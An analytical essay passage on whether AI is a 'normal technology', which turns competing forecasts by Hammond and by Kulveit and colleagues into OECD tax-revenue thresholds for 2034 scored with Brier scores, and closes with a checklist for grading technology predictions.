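In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies despite their enormous effects on society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They offer their view as a description of present-day AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it, so a critic can accept one part and reject another.

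In slides based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, building useful products, and spreading them through society. These stages take different amounts of time, and a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it is useful. According to a summary for students at Aalborg University, the essay therefore argues that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. It recommends policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover.

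Bullock and colleagues describe a case that fits this view. A tax department used a model to identify fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye reasoned similarly from earlier technologies that had not swept away the state, and they scored 2. But "no change" would have been a poor forecast for surveillance, and existing institutions coped with online trade only after getting new rules, which took about twenty years.

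The record cannot show whether AI might speed up its own adoption. A capable model might write a tax department's missing procedure, which the internet could not do. In Hammond's scenario for 2028 to 2031, AI systems similarly learn to do employees' work by watching them, so the usual delays shrink sharply. Hammond therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about something researchers will be able to observe within a few years.

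One reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if true, that has no bearing on whether the essay is right. More usefully, a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The reviewer also expects people to misinterpret the word "normal".

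### Turning one claim into forecasts

Hammond expects income to move from workers to the owners of capital, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but they disagree about taxes. In Hammond's scenario, American tax revenue falls between 2032 and 2035, partly because AI accountants make everyone's affairs harder to audit. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to rely on taxes on AI profits instead. Comparing revenue from labour taxes with total tax revenue can separate these views. If both fall, Hammond's account looks better, but if only revenue from labour taxes falls, Kulveit and colleagues' account does.

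The OECD publishes figures for both. Personal income tax and social security contributions, which come mostly from work, averaged 17.0% of GDP in 2023, the latest year with a full breakdown in the OECD's 2025 figures. They were 16.4% in 1990, 16.9% in 2000 and 15.8% in 2010, after the financial crisis. A threshold of 15.0% would therefore require an unusually large fall. Total tax revenue was 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and a reasonable threshold is 31.5%, its level in 2010. The tax year 2034 falls within Hammond's dates.

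If tax rates stay the same, labour taxes will reach the threshold when labour's share of GDP has fallen by about 12% (1 − 15.0 ÷ 17.0), for example from 60% to about 53%. In practice the fall would have to be larger, because some personal income tax comes from dividends and other capital income.

Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of income in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a drop to 53% would be a clear break with the past. In 2025, a record of about 72% of people aged 15 to 64 in OECD countries had jobs, so employment had not collapsed either.

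A 15% probability seems fair for a fall of the required size by 2034. The probability for all taxes should be lower, perhaps 10%, because governments could tax profits or consumption more heavily. The "no change" baseline assigns a 5% chance to crossing either threshold, to allow for a deep recession.

| Forecast for 2034 (OECD average) | Forecaster | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
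|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour taxes below 15.0% of GDP | Estimate | 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| Labour taxes below 15.0% of GDP | Baseline | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| All taxes below 31.5% of GDP | Estimate | 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |
| All taxes below 31.5% of GDP | Baseline | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

If labour taxes stay above the threshold, the 5% baseline scores better than the 15% estimate, but only by 0.02. If they fall below it, the 15% estimate scores better by 0.18. On average, the 15% estimate scores better whenever the true chance is above 10%, the midpoint between the two. Someone who believed the claim and forecast 60% would score 0.16 if it came true and 0.36 if it did not.

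The grader should also check the cause, because governments might simply cut income tax. The OECD calculates the tax on an average wage each year, and for a single worker it was 34.9% of labour costs in 2024. If that figure had dropped sharply by 2034, the forecast could come true for reasons unrelated to AI. Since Hammond wrote about the United States, the grader should run both tests on American figures as well.

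### A checklist for reading such claims

1. Copy the exact words. Admirers credit *The Sovereign Individual* with predicting bitcoin, but RadicalxChange points out that the book describes digital money backed by real gold. Its forecast that private money would displace national currencies scored 0.
2. Look for a date, a number and a probability. Timothy May gave untraceable trade ten years, so a grader can tell that he was more than a decade too early. He scored 1.
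3. List everyone who has to cooperate, and what each would lose by doing so. Goldsmith scored 2 for identifying the companies that governments could put pressure on. Louis Freeh scored 0, and the software companies he needed stood to lose foreign customers.
4. Consider methods that the state does not have yet. The forecast that mobile high earners would escape tax scored 0, partly because governments later made foreign banks report their customers.
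5. Work out how much of the total the affected people account for. The forecast that welfare states would collapse scored 0, partly because even the top 1% of American earners provide only about a fifth of federal revenue through income tax.
6. If the claim describes two futures, find out what decides between them. Lessig scored 2 because he explained why shops would want to identify their customers.
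7. Compare the claim with "no change" and with the existing trend. David Brin scored 2 for predicting the spread of cameras, but anyone who extended the trend in camera sales would have done as well.
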